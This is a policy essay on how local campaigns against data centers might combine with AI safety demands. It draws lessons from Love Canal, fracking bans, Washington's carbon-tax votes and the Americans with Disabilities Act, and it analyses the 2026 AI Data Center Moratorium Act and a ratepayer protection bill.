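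The residents of Love Canal had a narrow demand. They wanted the government to buy their homes so they could leave. In August 1978 the state agreed to buy the 239 homes closest to the canal, then fenced them off, leaving about 700 families outside the fence. The state offered those families a safety plan and a $200,000 fund for medical and other expenses, but they kept protesting, carrying coffins to the state capitol and picketing through the winter. They also surveyed their neighbors' health. Officials dismissed the survey at first, but in February 1979 the state recommended that more pregnant women and small children leave. In October 1980 President Jimmy Carter agreed to let everyone leave and to pay for their homes.

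Carter said that "there must never be, in our country, another Love Canal" (quoted in The World's *Love Canal & Lois Gibbs 35 Years Later*, 2013). In December 1980 Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund. Lawmakers used the publicity from Love Canal to push for it, according to Kleiman's *Love Canal*. The law lets the government clean up hazardous waste sites anywhere in the country and make the responsible companies pay. Taxes on the oil and chemical industries went into a fund for sites where nobody else would pay.

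Politicians did much of the work of widening the fight, while the residents kept demanding what they had always wanted. Nobody had to accept a new belief to remain in the homeowners association. A family that wanted to move had no reason to object to a law about dumps in other states, and the law's supporters needed the family's story much more than its views on environmental policy. The neighbors of a data center could play a similar role in the debate over a national law by testifying about what happened to them, without campaigning for AI rules. That works less well if the law is about something that hasn't happened to them, such as a model escaping human control.

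Superfund still exists, but it was short of money for a long time. Its taxes on industry expired in 1995, and Congress didn't restore them until 2021 and 2022.

### From "not in my backyard" to everyone's backyard

The organized movement mostly came after Love Canal. Gibbs received more than 3,000 letters from people around the country who wanted help with toxic waste near their homes, according to Goldman Environmental Prize's *Lois Gibbs*. In response, she founded the Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste, now CHEJ, which EBSCO's *Citizens' Clearinghouse for Hazardous Waste Is Founded* dates to 1981. Kleiman writes of campaigns in hundreds of cities, and the clearinghouse's network eventually grew to some seven thousand community groups.

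Companies and officials often accused such groups of selfishness. The phrase "not in my backyard" implies that a hazard has to go somewhere and that the complainers want someone else to have it. Many groups answered with the slogan "not in anyone's backyard", for a practical reason. When one town blocks a landfill or an incinerator, the company looks for another town. If people in the two towns know each other, those in the first can see that their victory has become a neighbor's problem, and the towns can agree to refuse together. If enough places refuse, disposal becomes expensive and companies have a reason to produce less waste. Activists called this "plugging the toilet". A group that began by opposing a single landfill could gradually come to demand changes in how factories operate everywhere.

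The same argument works for data centers up to a point. Matthews, North Carolina, and the place its developer went next both had a reason to want a statewide rule. If every place refuses, companies have to build fewer data centers or use less electricity and water in each. Taken to its logical end, the argument leads to a statewide or national moratorium. Some AI safety campaigns also want a moratorium, since fewer computers might slow AI development.

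But the argument doesn't lead to safety testing, because noise and water use have no bearing on whether an AI model could help someone make a weapon. Someone has to raise that risk separately, and residents who accepted every earlier step may still dismiss it. Love Canal is therefore a weaker precedent for general AI regulation than for a broader moratorium. Proposition 15 is a closer precedent for general regulation, because people who had objected to particular sites had to judge a whole technology.

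CHEJ mentions no one who left as the demand grew, though an organization is unlikely to dwell on departures when describing its own origins. It also says little about the renters in the roughly 240 low-income apartments near the canal, many of whom were Black. Gibbs told PBS that the news coverage favored white homeowners like herself over these renters, who were also protesting.

### Fracking in New York and Denton

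Fracking, short for hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals underground at high pressure to crack rock and release oil or gas. By 2008 companies wanted to use it to extract gas from rock beneath upstate New York. Residents worried about their drinking water, air pollution, noise, and heavy industry in farming areas, while many landowners hoped to earn money by leasing their land to drillers. The Howell hearings drew similar groups.

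The opponents worked at the town and state levels at the same time. Many towns banned drilling through their zoning rules, and in June 2014 New York's highest court upheld their power to do so in cases from Dryden and Middlefield. The state had been holding back permits since 2008 while it studied the risks. In December 2014 Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a statewide ban, citing a review of the health evidence. The legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020, and it still stands.

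Alex Beauchamp, who works for the advocacy group Food and Water Watch, remembers many Republicans being angry about fracking early in the New York campaign. Teirstein and Yoder, in *America's data center backlash is bipartisan*, report that Beauchamp expected other states to follow New York. Instead the issue split by party, as fossil fuel lobbyists and Republican officials described the movement as an environmentalist plot against energy production and working people. Only five states now ban fracking. Kamala Harris promised in 2019 to ban it nationally, and Donald Trump attacked her for that in the 2024 election.

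This is one organizer's memory, more than ten years later, and Beauchamp had a reason to draw the comparison because Food and Water Watch was campaigning for a data center moratorium in New York at the time. Still, the sequence suggests that the danger came after the state victory, when fracking became a national question about energy and climate change. In 2010, a Republican dairy farmer who feared for a well could oppose drilling without taking a position on fossil fuels. By 2019, opposing fracking was closer to supporting one party's energy policy. But Democrats and Republicans were moving apart on energy anyway, so fracking might have divided them even if the campaign had never left New York. Opinion on data centers could split by party in the same way, and may have started to.

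Denton, Texas, a college city north of Dallas and Fort Worth, had gas wells close to houses. Residents first pressed the city for stricter rules, then collected signatures for a ban on fracking within city limits. In November 2014, a month before New York's announcement, about 59% of voters approved it. The Texas Oil and Gas Association and the state's land office sued the next day.

The legislature then made the lawsuits mostly irrelevant. In May 2015 Governor Greg Abbott signed House Bill 40, which prevents Texas cities from banning fracking and lets them regulate only aboveground effects, such as noise, lights and traffic, and only in commercially reasonable ways. Denton repealed its ban in June. The law, which is still in force, also limited every other city in Texas, including those that had never considered a ban and some that already had rules on drilling.

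Denton's campaigners made a narrow demand, a rule about one activity in one city, and won a clear majority in a conservative state. They still lost because the state had the power to overrule them and the oil and gas industry had more influence in the state capital than they did. A group that wins locally may therefore need allies elsewhere in the state to keep its victory, but those allies don't have to share its reasons. Other cities that wanted to keep control of their own land would have been natural partners against House Bill 40, even if they didn't oppose fracking.

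The politics of data centers in Texas look very different so far from those behind House Bill 40. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *What can history teach us about data center resistance?* that Abbott announced a moratorium in August 2026. But a governor can change course again, particularly after an election.

### The cases side by side

| | Nuclear power in California | Toxic waste at Love Canal | Fracking in New York | Fracking in Denton |
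|---|---|---|---|---|
| First complaint | A plant on a scenic headland | Chemicals in yards and a school | Water, air, noise and industry in farm areas | Gas wells near homes |
| Partners | Ranchers, students, conservationists, people from the far left and far right | Homeowners, renters, a volunteer scientist | Residents of both parties, environmental groups, town governments | City residents |
| Moment of widening | A booklet against nuclear power itself, then a 1976 vote on the whole state | Carter and Congress took up the problem of old dumps in 1980 | Town bans and a statewide campaign ran together | None; the state widened the conflict |
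| Who joined or left | The Sierra Club split, then joined; most voters rejected the broad measure | Thousands of groups joined later; little record of anyone leaving | Many Republicans left, mostly after the ban | The state government sided with the industry |
| Resulting law | A ban on new plants until a way to dispose of the waste exists | Superfund | A statewide ban | A state law against local bans |
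| Does it still stand? | Yes, though the state is studying new reactors | Yes, after years without its industry taxes | Yes | Yes; the city's own ban lasted about seven months |

The lasting restrictions all concern the hazard that local opponents first objected to. California's law stops new nuclear plants, Superfund cleans up toxic dumps, and New York's law stops fracking. None required those opponents to support rules about something else. Proposition 15 comes closest, since it expanded objections to particular sites into a safety demand covering every reactor in the state, and it lost badly.

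### What three cases cannot prove

The way the cases were chosen is a bigger problem than their small number. A campaign cannot win a state or federal law unless somebody asks for one, so almost all the campaigns behind such laws will be ones that widened their demands. Suppose 100 local groups widened their demands and five of them won a law. Historians would write about the five, and a reader might conclude that widening works, although it failed 95 times. A fair comparison would include all 100, along with groups that kept their demands narrow, some of which got exactly what they wanted.

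Other causes could explain much of what happened. Utilities canceled more than 60 planned U.S. nuclear reactors between 1975 and 1980, many because of rising costs, so California might have built few new plants even without its law. Congress passed Superfund in the weeks after Ronald Reagan beat Carter and Republicans won the Senate, and the bill's supporters accepted a weaker version because they expected to get less the following year. New York produced little natural gas compared with Texas, and gas prices were low in 2014, so the ban cost the state and the industry much less than a Texas ban would have. The table doesn't separate the effect of a campaign's message from these circumstances.

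All of the cases also began with neighbors. A campaign that many groups build together from the start may behave differently, because the groups agree on a shared list of demands before anyone else joins.

Including other fights would change the table. In the 1970s, Minnesota farmers opposed a high-voltage power line across their land. After losing in hearings and in court, they turned to sabotage. Calling themselves "bolt weevils", they shot out thousands of glass insulators and toppled transmission towers. The governor sent state troopers, and the company finished the line. The case is well known largely because Barry Casper and Paul Wellstone wrote a book about it. A group that added a demand, argued about it and stopped meeting would have left a few lines in a local newspaper at most.

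Researchers can still avoid this gap in the record for data centers. Heatmap and Data Center Watch already track local disputes, including ones that opponents lose. Researchers could take every group on such a list, note which ones adopt AI demands and when, and check a year later how many still meet, how many people come, and what they have won. This would include the groups that fail, though it would not be a randomized test.

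## Comparing past campaigns that combined many groups' demands

A national campaign on data centers and AI would probably need many organizations to agree on demands before appealing to the public. Washington State is a good place to see whether such agreement wins votes, because its voters decided on two similar climate measures two years apart, the first written by a small group and the second by a large alliance.

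### Initiative 732

In 2015 a small group called Carbon Washington collected more than 350,000 signatures for Initiative 732, a tax on the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. The group's founder, the economist Yoram Bauman, designed the initiative to be revenue-neutral. The state would have returned the money by cutting its sales tax from 6.5% to 5.5%, nearly eliminating the business tax on manufacturers, and giving rebates to low-income workers. Carbon Washington hoped that moderates and conservatives would accept a climate policy that didn't make the government bigger.

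The state already had a much larger climate coalition, the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, made up of environmental, labor and social justice groups. The alliance wanted to spend the money on clean energy, jobs and the communities with the most pollution. Fortune (2016) reports that last-minute talks on a joint measure failed. *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019) attributes the failure to a complicated discussion and "some miscommunication".

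Most of the alliance then opposed Initiative 732 or declined to support it. So did the state Democratic Party, which called it poorly written. The official argument against the measure in the state's voter guide came from the left rather than from business. Its signers included the president of the Washington State Labor Council and the director of OneAmerica, an immigrant rights group, according to Ballotpedia's *Washington Carbon Emission Tax and Sales Tax Reduction, Initiative 732 (2016)*.

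These groups wanted the money spent on their priorities, and they believed that a measure with such spending polled better. They also feared for the state budget. The state's budget office estimated that the measure would lose the state $200 million a year, while Carbon Washington expected a gain of at least $240 million. The groups also resented having no part in writing the measure. OneAmerica's leaders said that the organizers had "patronized and ignored" the concerns of communities of color.

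The Sierra Club's state chapter also lost people by refusing to support Initiative 732. Kyle Murphy, who co-directed the campaign for the measure, resigned from a chapter committee over the refusal, and another member left the club. One member had wanted the chapter to survey its members, as the state branch of the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, had done before endorsing the measure.

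### Initiative 1631

The alliance wrote the next measure, Initiative 1631, which had something for each partner. It would have charged large emitters a similar price but spent the revenue. At least 35% of the spending would have had to benefit the areas with the most pollution and the most vulnerable residents, and at least 10% would have had to go to projects formally endorsed by an Indian tribe. Fossil fuel workers would have had a fund of at least $50 million for lost wages and retraining. Unions, tribes and businesses would have had seats on the panels advising on the spending. The alliance also called the charge a "fee" instead of a tax.

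Ballotpedia's *Washington Initiative 1631, Carbon Emissions Fee Measure (2018)* lists endorsements from Microsoft, tribes including the Quinault and the Makah, unions representing nurses, grocery workers and teachers, and dozens of community and faith groups. Supporters called it the largest initiative coalition in the state's history. Groups that had fought Initiative 732, including OneAmerica and the state Democratic Party, campaigned for Initiative 1631. Carbon Washington also endorsed it, even though it dropped Initiative 732's tax cuts.

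But Initiative 1631 also lost people. Cliff Mass, a meteorologist who had signed the official argument for Initiative 732, signed the one against 1631. The head of the state's building trades unions, which opposed both measures, also signed the argument against 1631, and the state labor council does not appear among 1631's endorsers.

| | Initiative 732 (2016) | Initiative 1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
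| Price per ton of carbon dioxide | $15, then $25 after a year, rising slowly to $100 | $15, rising by $2 a year |
| Use of the money | Tax cuts and rebates | 70% clean air and energy, 25% water and forests, 5% communities |
| Votes in favor | 1,265,123 (40.75%) | 1,340,725 (43.44%) |
| Votes against | 1,839,414 (59.25%) | 1,745,703 (56.56%) |
| Spending in favor | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending against | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
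| Largest donor in favor | Audubon Society, $378,000 | The Nature Conservancy, $3.4 million |
| Largest donor against | Kaiser Aluminum, $450,000 | BP America, $13.15 million |

### What the two votes say about breadth

With hundreds of organizations and five times as much money, the measure won about 76,000 more votes, out of roughly 3.1 million. It still needed some 200,000 voters to change sides to pass. According to The Vidette's *Why do Washington voters struggle with climate change policies?*, it won a majority in only three of the state's 39 counties, in a year when Democrats did well statewide.

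Anderson and colleagues compared the two results in 6,038 precincts. The more Democratic precincts together added about 3.4 points to the statewide result, while the more Republican ones subtracted about 0.7. In the most Democratic tenth of the vote, Initiative 1631 did 12.5 points better than its predecessor. Widening the package therefore lost few conservative votes, partly because few conservatives had supported the earlier measure. Initiative 1631 failed because support barely rose in most liberal areas. Even if every left-leaning precinct had gained 12.5 points, the measure would have received 47.6%. Because these results are for precincts, not individual voters, they can't show how many people switched in each direction.

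A package of demands can lose if it attracts too few new supporters, even when almost no existing supporters leave. In the climate policy experiment, by contrast, adding social justice measures drove conservatives away.

Perhaps the endorsements mattered little because most voters were thinking about the price of energy. Anderson and colleagues estimated that either measure would have cost the average person about $266 a year, and that voters gave little weight to the tax cuts or spending that would have offset it. The University of Washington's *Why did I-1631 fail?* (2018) summarizes an article in which three researchers at the university's Center for Environmental Politics argue that voters particularly dislike new taxes whose benefits seem to go to other communities. If they are right, reserving money for each partner may have pleased the partners but put off people outside those groups.

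Opponents also attacked the exemptions for some industries, saying that six of the state's ten largest emitters, including a coal plant, would not have had to pay. A BP refinery manager made this complaint while insisting that the company supported a well-designed price on carbon.

It would be a mistake to read the 2.7 points as the effect of breadth, because so much else changed between the votes:

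- In 2016 supporters outspent opponents by about two to one, and in 2018 opponents outspent supporters by about two to one.
- The word "tax" became "fee".
- The money went to projects instead of tax cuts.
- One vote came in a presidential election and the other in a midterm that favored Democrats.

Initiative 1631 was probably hurt by the change in spending and probably helped by the good year for Democrats. An early October 2018 poll had 50% in favor and 14% undecided, according to Crosscut's *Washington voters reject carbon fees for second time* (2018), and then the opponents spent millions more on advertising. Anderson and colleagues cite research on California initiatives showing that measures starting at 51% support ended at 40% when opponents spent twice as much. If both sides had spent equally, the broad coalition might have gained considerably more than 2.7 points.

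But the coalition may itself have attracted that money. Oil companies had little reason to spend heavily in 2016, when much of the left was already campaigning against the tax. Two years later they faced a united left with $16 million. Anderson and colleagues also suggest that Initiative 1631 galvanized its opponents. A coalition that looks able to win has to expect such opposition, and AI companies would have far more to spend than a township's developer.

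Sightline Institute's *I-1631 Didn't Pass* (2018), from an environmental think tank in Seattle, offers campaign money and the public's habit of rejecting taxes and fees as explanations. That habit would explain both defeats, whatever the size of the coalition. It is also a reason not to apply the result directly to data centers, since a moratorium or a safety testing law would not add a visible charge to anyone's fuel bill. Washington is also unusual in its low level of local fossil fuel interests and its heavy reliance on indirect taxes, such as sales taxes (Karceski, *Efforts to tax carbon in Washington State*, 2022).

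The clearest warning for AI campaigners is that polls can overstate support for a law before opponents have campaigned against it. Just before the 2018 vote, Anderson and colleagues asked people across the country about a measure like Initiative 1631, and 67% said they would vote for it. People in Washington, who had lived through the campaigns, were about 20 points less favorable than similar people elsewhere. Their views on 11 other environmental policies showed no such gap. Most of the 68% of Americans who say the government has done too little to regulate AI have never seen an advertisement against a particular AI law.

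Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *The Politics of Carbon Taxes at the State Level* concludes from the episode that appealing to a broad progressive coalition may be the best route in other liberal states. But the final version of the study, published four years later (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor 2023), forecasts that no other state is liberal enough to pass either measure. A broad progressive coalition may still be the best approach available for a ballot campaign, but the forecast suggests that it would not be enough.

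*Comparing public support for nuclear and wind energy in Washington State* describes how environmentalists turned from the ballot to the legislature, which passed a "cap and invest" law in 2021. The law puts a price on carbon by limiting total emissions and making large emitters buy permits. In November 2024, the state's voters, who had twice declined to create a carbon price, voted by about 62% to 38% to keep the law, though by then its revenue was already paying for things they could see.

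### The Americans with Disabilities Act

Like Initiative 1631, the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 had many partners, but they shared essentially one demand instead of many. The Act banned discrimination against disabled people at work, in public services, and in businesses such as shops and restaurants.

The groups behind the Americans with Disabilities Act did not have identical interests. A curb ramp helps a wheelchair user but removes the edge that a blind person finds with a cane. Deaf people needed interpreters and telephone relay services, while people with epilepsy or a history of mental illness mostly needed employers to stop refusing to hire them. People with HIV faced open fear. But the groups had worked together before. In 1977, more than a hundred protesters with various disabilities occupied a federal building in San Francisco for over three weeks to demand that the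 government enforce an earlier, narrower law.

In May 1990, shortly before the House passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, Representative Jim Chapman of Texas proposed an amendment to let employers move anyone with a communicable disease out of a food-handling job, even if the disease could not spread through food, as long as the worker got another job at no financial loss. The amendment was widely understood to be about HIV. The restaurant industry supported it, arguing that customers would stay away whatever the medical evidence. The House adopted the amendment by 199 votes to 187 and then passed the bill by 403 to 20. The Senate told its negotiators to accept the amendment.

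At that point, most of the coalition could have had almost everything it wanted by giving up one small group of workers. The disability groups refused, and told Congress and the White House that they would rather lose the bill. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the amendment. Senator Orrin Hatch then offered a substitute that required the health secretary to publish a list of diseases that spread through food. Employers could bar only people with those diseases from handling food. The Senate accepted this 99 to 1 and rejected an attempt to restore Chapman's version, 61 to 39. The House also voted against restoring it, 224 to 180. President George H. W. Bush signed the law on July 26.

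The wording of the bill probably did a lot to hold the groups together. It protected anyone with a physical or mental impairment that "substantially limits" a major life activity, anyone with a record of one, and anyone whom others regarded as having one. Because the bill used this general definition instead of a list of conditions, every group depended on the same wording. If Congress could exclude one diagnosis because the public feared it, people with epilepsy or schizophrenia had reason to think theirs might be next.

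AIDS organizations had also helped the coalition. Chai Feldblum, a lawyer who worked on AIDS for the American Civil Liberties Union, helped draft and negotiate the bill. The coalition's earlier compromises had also spread the losses among its members. In 1989 it gave up the right to sue for damages beyond what existing civil rights law allowed, in return for the bill covering a wide range of businesses. Every partner gave something up in that deal but kept its protection.

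The coalition's strong position also makes its loyalty less surprising. The president supported the bill and only 20 House members had voted against it, so threatening to abandon it was less risky than it would have been for a bill that was barely passing. The Hatch amendment gave nervous legislators a way to vote for food safety without singling out HIV.

The coalition's solidarity had limits. The Americans with Disabilities Act excludes people who currently use illegal drugs and a list of conditions that includes compulsive gambling, kleptomania and what it called transsexualism. Senators hostile to these groups demanded most of that list in 1989, and the coalition accepted it. None of the excluded groups had as strong a standing in the coalition as the AIDS organizations.

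A data center coalition would find it hard to write a single rule that protects all its partners in the same way. Requiring early public notice and a vote on each project would serve most of them, but not someone who fears an uncontrollable AI model. If a company offered to move the site in return for the coalition dropping its demand for safety testing, the neighbors would have no reason to fear losing their own protections next.

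### Studies of many campaigns

A few researchers have compared large numbers of campaigns. In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), the sociologist William Gamson studied a random sample of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Because the sample was random, it included groups that collapsed and that few people remember. He recorded whether opponents came to accept each group as a legitimate voice and whether the people it represented gained new benefits.

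About half of the 53 groups won new benefits. Groups with a single demand did better than groups with several, and groups that wanted to remove their opponents from power almost always failed. This supports keeping a campaign narrow, but groups that want to replace those in charge are also likely to have many other demands, so the two effects are hard to separate in such a small sample.

Later researchers reanalyzed Gamson's data. Steedly and Foley (1979) found that groups were more successful if they had specific, limited goals, and also if they had more alliances. A group can have both, as the disability coalition did. Goldstone (1980) was more skeptical, arguing that a group's organization and tactics made little difference once you set aside the groups that wanted to displace their opponents, and that successes tended to come during national crises. The findings may also not apply to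 Facebook groups about data centers, which are very different from nineteenth-century labor unions.

Two newer studies look at lobbying coalitions, in which organizations take the same side on a particular proposal. In *When Diversity Works* (2019), the political scientist Wiebke Marie Junk studied coalitions on 50 policy issues in five European countries. Diverse coalitions, such as those that united business groups with citizens' groups, had an advantage on issues that received a lot of public attention but not on obscure ones. Junk argues that varied partners signal broad support, which politicians care about mainly when voters are watching, while reaching agreement takes effort on any issue. Data centers were getting attention in 2026, but technical rules for testing AI models may get less, and a diverse coalition might then not be worth the effort.

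Most bills in the US Congress die because a committee never takes them up. Geoffrey Lorenz's *Prioritized Interests* (2020) examined several thousand bills introduced between 2005 and 2014 and the organizations that took positions on them. Committees were more likely to consider a bill if its supporters represented many different kinds of interests. Lorenz argues that committee leaders have limited time and see varied support as a sign that a bill can pass. Some of this correlation could arise because organizations may prefer to endorse bills that already look likely to advance. Committee consideration is also only an early step, and thousands of bills get a hearing but go no further.

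Gamson's results don't conflict with Junk's and Lorenz's, because Gamson counted the demands a group made, while Junk and Lorenz counted the kinds of partners behind one position. Neither Junk nor Lorenz tested whether adding each partner's demands to a bill helps it. If a farm bureau, a union and an AI safety group all endorsed a bill to make data centers pay for their own power lines, Lorenz would count that as diverse support, even though the bill didn't cover AI models.

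## Choosing between one combined bill and separate bills

Groups that agree to work together still have to decide what to support jointly. They can write a combined bill that includes several groups' demands, so that a legislator must accept all or none of them. They can write separate bills and campaign for each other's. Or they can sign a shared statement of principles and debate legislation later.

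| Form | What a partner has to do | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Combined bill | Defend every clause | Legislators may reject its demand because they dislike someone else's |
| Separate bills with the same backers | Spend time and money on a bill its members may not care about | Its allies may stop helping once their own bill passes |
| Shared statement | Sign | Very little, apart from complaints from members |

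Partners can agree on the odds and still disagree about whether to combine their bills. Suppose a plain halt on data center construction has a 10% chance of becoming law, a separate AI safety bill has a 4% chance, and a bill combining them would have a 6% chance. Combining them would improve the AI safety groups' odds and worsen the neighbors'. Someone who values the two laws equally would narrowly prefer separate bills, which would produce 0.14 laws on average instead of 0.12. Both groups gain only if the combined bill's chance is above 10%. That could happen if each cause brings in legislators who don't much mind the other's demand, like the residents who kept the package from failing in the invented town.

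### What the Sanders bill would stop

The main example of a combined bill is the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S. 4214), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. Ocasio-Cortez formally introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, in June.

The bill would immediately stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centers nationwide. It covers sites of any size that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of computers. An ordinary data center without such equipment could go ahead, even if its neighbors had the same complaints about noise and farmland.

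Neighbors of a planned AI data center would gain the most from the halt. Construction could not "commence or proceed", so the bill would stop projects already under way, unlike many local moratoriums, including Birmingham's. The halt would most directly hurt AI companies, construction workers on unfinished sites, landowners with a pending sale, and towns that expected the tax revenue. Companies would also object to the ban on upgrades, a word the bill doesn't define. The ban might stop a company from replacing old equipment in a building that nobody has complained about.

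### The conditions for lifting the halt

The moratorium would last until Congress passed one or more laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended it. The second and third columns below are mostly inferences from each group's interests.

| Condition | Who gains | Who is likely to object |
|---|---|---|
| The federal government approves AI products before release | AI safety, privacy and civil rights groups | AI companies, opponents of regulation |
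| Policies prevent AI from displacing workers | Unions, people worried about their jobs | Employers who want to automate |
| The public shares the wealth that AI companies generate | Campaigners against inequality | Investors, many Republicans |
| New data centers don't raise consumers' utility bills | Households | Developers, some utilities |
| They don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental groups | Developers, gas producers |
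| Affected communities can approve or reject them | Neighbors, local governments | Developers, landowners, some state governments |
| They receive no government subsidies | Critics of tax breaks in both parties | States and towns that use tax breaks to attract business |
| They create union jobs with strong labor standards | Building unions | Nonunion contractors |

Only the first condition deals with catastrophic AI risk, and AI safety groups might find it both too broad and too narrow. The bill doesn't define "artificial intelligence products", so the government might have to approve a photo editor as well as a powerful new model. But approval before release might not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

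The condition on community approval could matter a great deal to local groups because a town cannot secure a veto for itself. Texas overrode Denton's fracking ban with a state law, and a federal law giving communities a veto could prevent a state from doing the same with data centers. But the bill doesn't define an affected community. Part of the land for the Howell project lay in the next township, so it would be unclear whether one township could approve the project if the other rejected it.

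The last condition promises building unions work on good terms after the halt, but they would have no work on AI data centers during it. That promise may not be enough to win their support. Washington's building trades opposed both of that state's carbon measures, even though the second included money for workers.

Some of the conditions would be very hard to meet if the courts read them strictly. For example, it may be impossible to build a large data center that has no effect on climate change or anyone's electricity bill. This would please people who want a permanent ban. It is less useful to AI safety groups that hope to trade an end to the halt for safety rules, because companies have little reason to bargain over conditions they can never satisfy and would do better to campaign for repeal.

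Repeal would also be legally simple. One Congress can't bind the next, so a later law could end the halt without meeting any of the conditions. The list of conditions is therefore a bargaining position that lasts as long as its supporters have the votes to keep it. To end the halt with less opposition, a future Congress could pass rules on electricity bills and local consent, which would satisfy many of the original opponents, and leave out the approval of AI products.

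The bill also requires the Energy Department to publish a report on every AI data center each quarter. The reports would cover water, energy, emissions, noise, cooling chemicals and jobs, along with any agreements about land, utilities or dealings with governments. The department could issue subpoenas and inspect sites. People angry about non-disclosure agreements would benefit, and a campaign could probably add a clause like this to almost any data center bill without losing any partners.

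### The findings and the export ban

Bills often begin with findings, a list of facts and reasons that has no direct legal effect. S. 4214 has 16, mostly quotations from technology executives and AI researchers. Of the ten under the heading of catastrophic consequences, six are at least partly about lost jobs. One of the ten is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a "10 to 20 percent chance" that AI will "wipe us out". The remaining six of the 16 findings list calls to regulate or pause AI, including one from Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

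Only one finding is about a particular data center, a Meta project in Louisiana that the bill describes as the size of Manhattan. None mentions water, noise or farmland. The stated reasons for the halt are therefore almost entirely about AI itself, although its most obvious beneficiaries are people with local grievances. The findings give AI safety groups official recognition of their main concern. The likely objectors are legislators who dislike data centers but find talk of extinction far-fetched, and people on the labor left who think such talk distracts from jobs. Deleting the findings would not change what the bill does, so they are probably the easiest thing for its sponsors to give up.

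The last part of the bill would ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, presents the ban as a way to stop a global race toward an AI "that destroys the planet". The ban also addresses the objection that a halt in the United States would just move construction abroad.

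The export ban could be extremely broad. A country would need laws comparable to the whole list of conditions, including those on wealth sharing and union labor, and probably no country has them. Chipmakers and allied governments would object. People who worry about AI development abroad would gain, but a resident fighting a rezoning would get nothing. The ban may also slow the bill, because another committee could fail to act on it. LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) shows that the House sent the bill to the Foreign Affairs Committee as well as Energy and Commerce, presumably because of the ban.

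### Who supports the bill

LegiScan lists Ocasio-Cortez and 14 cosponsors on the House bill, all Democrats. The House count had not changed by September, and the Senate bill had no cosponsors, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal. Only about 7% of the more than 200 House Democrats had signed on, although most Democratic voters tell pollsters they favor a national halt.

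The bill has at least one prominent supporter on the right, Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist. Bannon said no other issue unites "disparate elements of our country" as much at the populist level. His support has not brought in any Republican legislators. Senator Tim Sheehy of Montana blamed "globalist and communist lobbying" for attacks on data centers, and the investor Joe Lonsdale, a Trump donor, said that people who want to ban them "want America to lose".

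Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the top Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, called for a national moratorium on June 24, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House bill, as Siegel (2026) reported in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*. But he isn't on LegiScan's list of sponsors. In committee the next month, he asked for guardrails to protect "our air, our water, our power grid", which are all local concerns. Perhaps he wants a halt without the AI conditions, or perhaps he expects to run the committee and would rather write a new bill than sponsor a colleague's.

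The AI conditions can't fully explain the short list of sponsors. Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, described weak support for a moratorium in general. Many members of Congress may think a national halt goes too far.

Outside Congress, the bill's main backers talk mostly about its local parts. Food & Water Watch helps lead a coalition of more than 500 organizations that want a national halt. Its *The New Coalition Taking on Big Tech's AI Data Centers* (2026) names the eight groups on the coordinating committee, which include environmental, medical and consumer groups but no AI safety organization. Food & Water Watch's *Congress* is a letter for supporters to send to Congress. It urges support for the bill because of water, energy costs, the climate and disruption to communities, and mentions neither extinction nor the approval of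 AI products.

This may be good salesmanship, since the argument about resources does best in message tests. But it means many of the bill's supporters have probably never considered its AI clauses. An opponent could point those clauses out later, which would make it clearer how many of the 500 organizations support them.

The bill's prospects improved somewhat in November, when Democrats won both chambers. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) describes a November 17 press conference where two newly elected members joined the call for a moratorium. Jim McGovern, a cosponsor and the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor, also attended. Representative Chellie Pingree of Maine, who isn't on LegiScan's list of sponsors, talked about energy costs, the grid, and air and water. Bills expire when a Congress ends in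 early January, so the sponsors will have to introduce this one again. That gives them a chance to ask people like Pingree and Pallone which parts they would sponsor, and to decide whether to keep the package together.

### Two bills about electricity costs

Two other bills in Congress deal with a single local grievance, the cost of supplying data centers with electricity.

The Ratepayer Protection Act, H.R. 9340, came from Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, and Kathy Castor, a Florida Democrat. It would require each state's utility regulator to consider a standard under which data centers that need at least 100 megawatts pay the full cost of the power plants and lines built to serve them. States could reject the standard. The House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill 52–0 on July 21, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *House Committee Approves Package to Address Data Centers'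 Growing Energy Demands* (2026). Committee leaders had narrowed the bill to data centers, leaving out factories and other large users, and the data center industry's main trade group complained.

The committee voted separately on related grid bills that day. Ten members opposed one about transmission technology without holding up the others, which is one practical benefit of separate bills.

On September 16 the House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act 417–3. All three votes against it came from progressive Democrats, after some progressives had complained that the bill was too weak (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026, *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers*). Pallone called it "imperfect" but did not try to block it.

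The bill then stalled in the Senate. Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, blocked an attempt to pass it without a vote, objecting that it was essentially voluntary. On September 30, a motion to take it up got 57 of the 60 votes it needed (Roll Call, *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again*, 2026). All 53 Republicans and four Democrats voted yes. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless", while the Republican leader, John Thune, accused Democrats of denying Republicans a win before the election. Both explanations are plausible. The bill's main Senate champion, Jon Husted of Ohio, was in a difficult race and facing attack ads over data centers.

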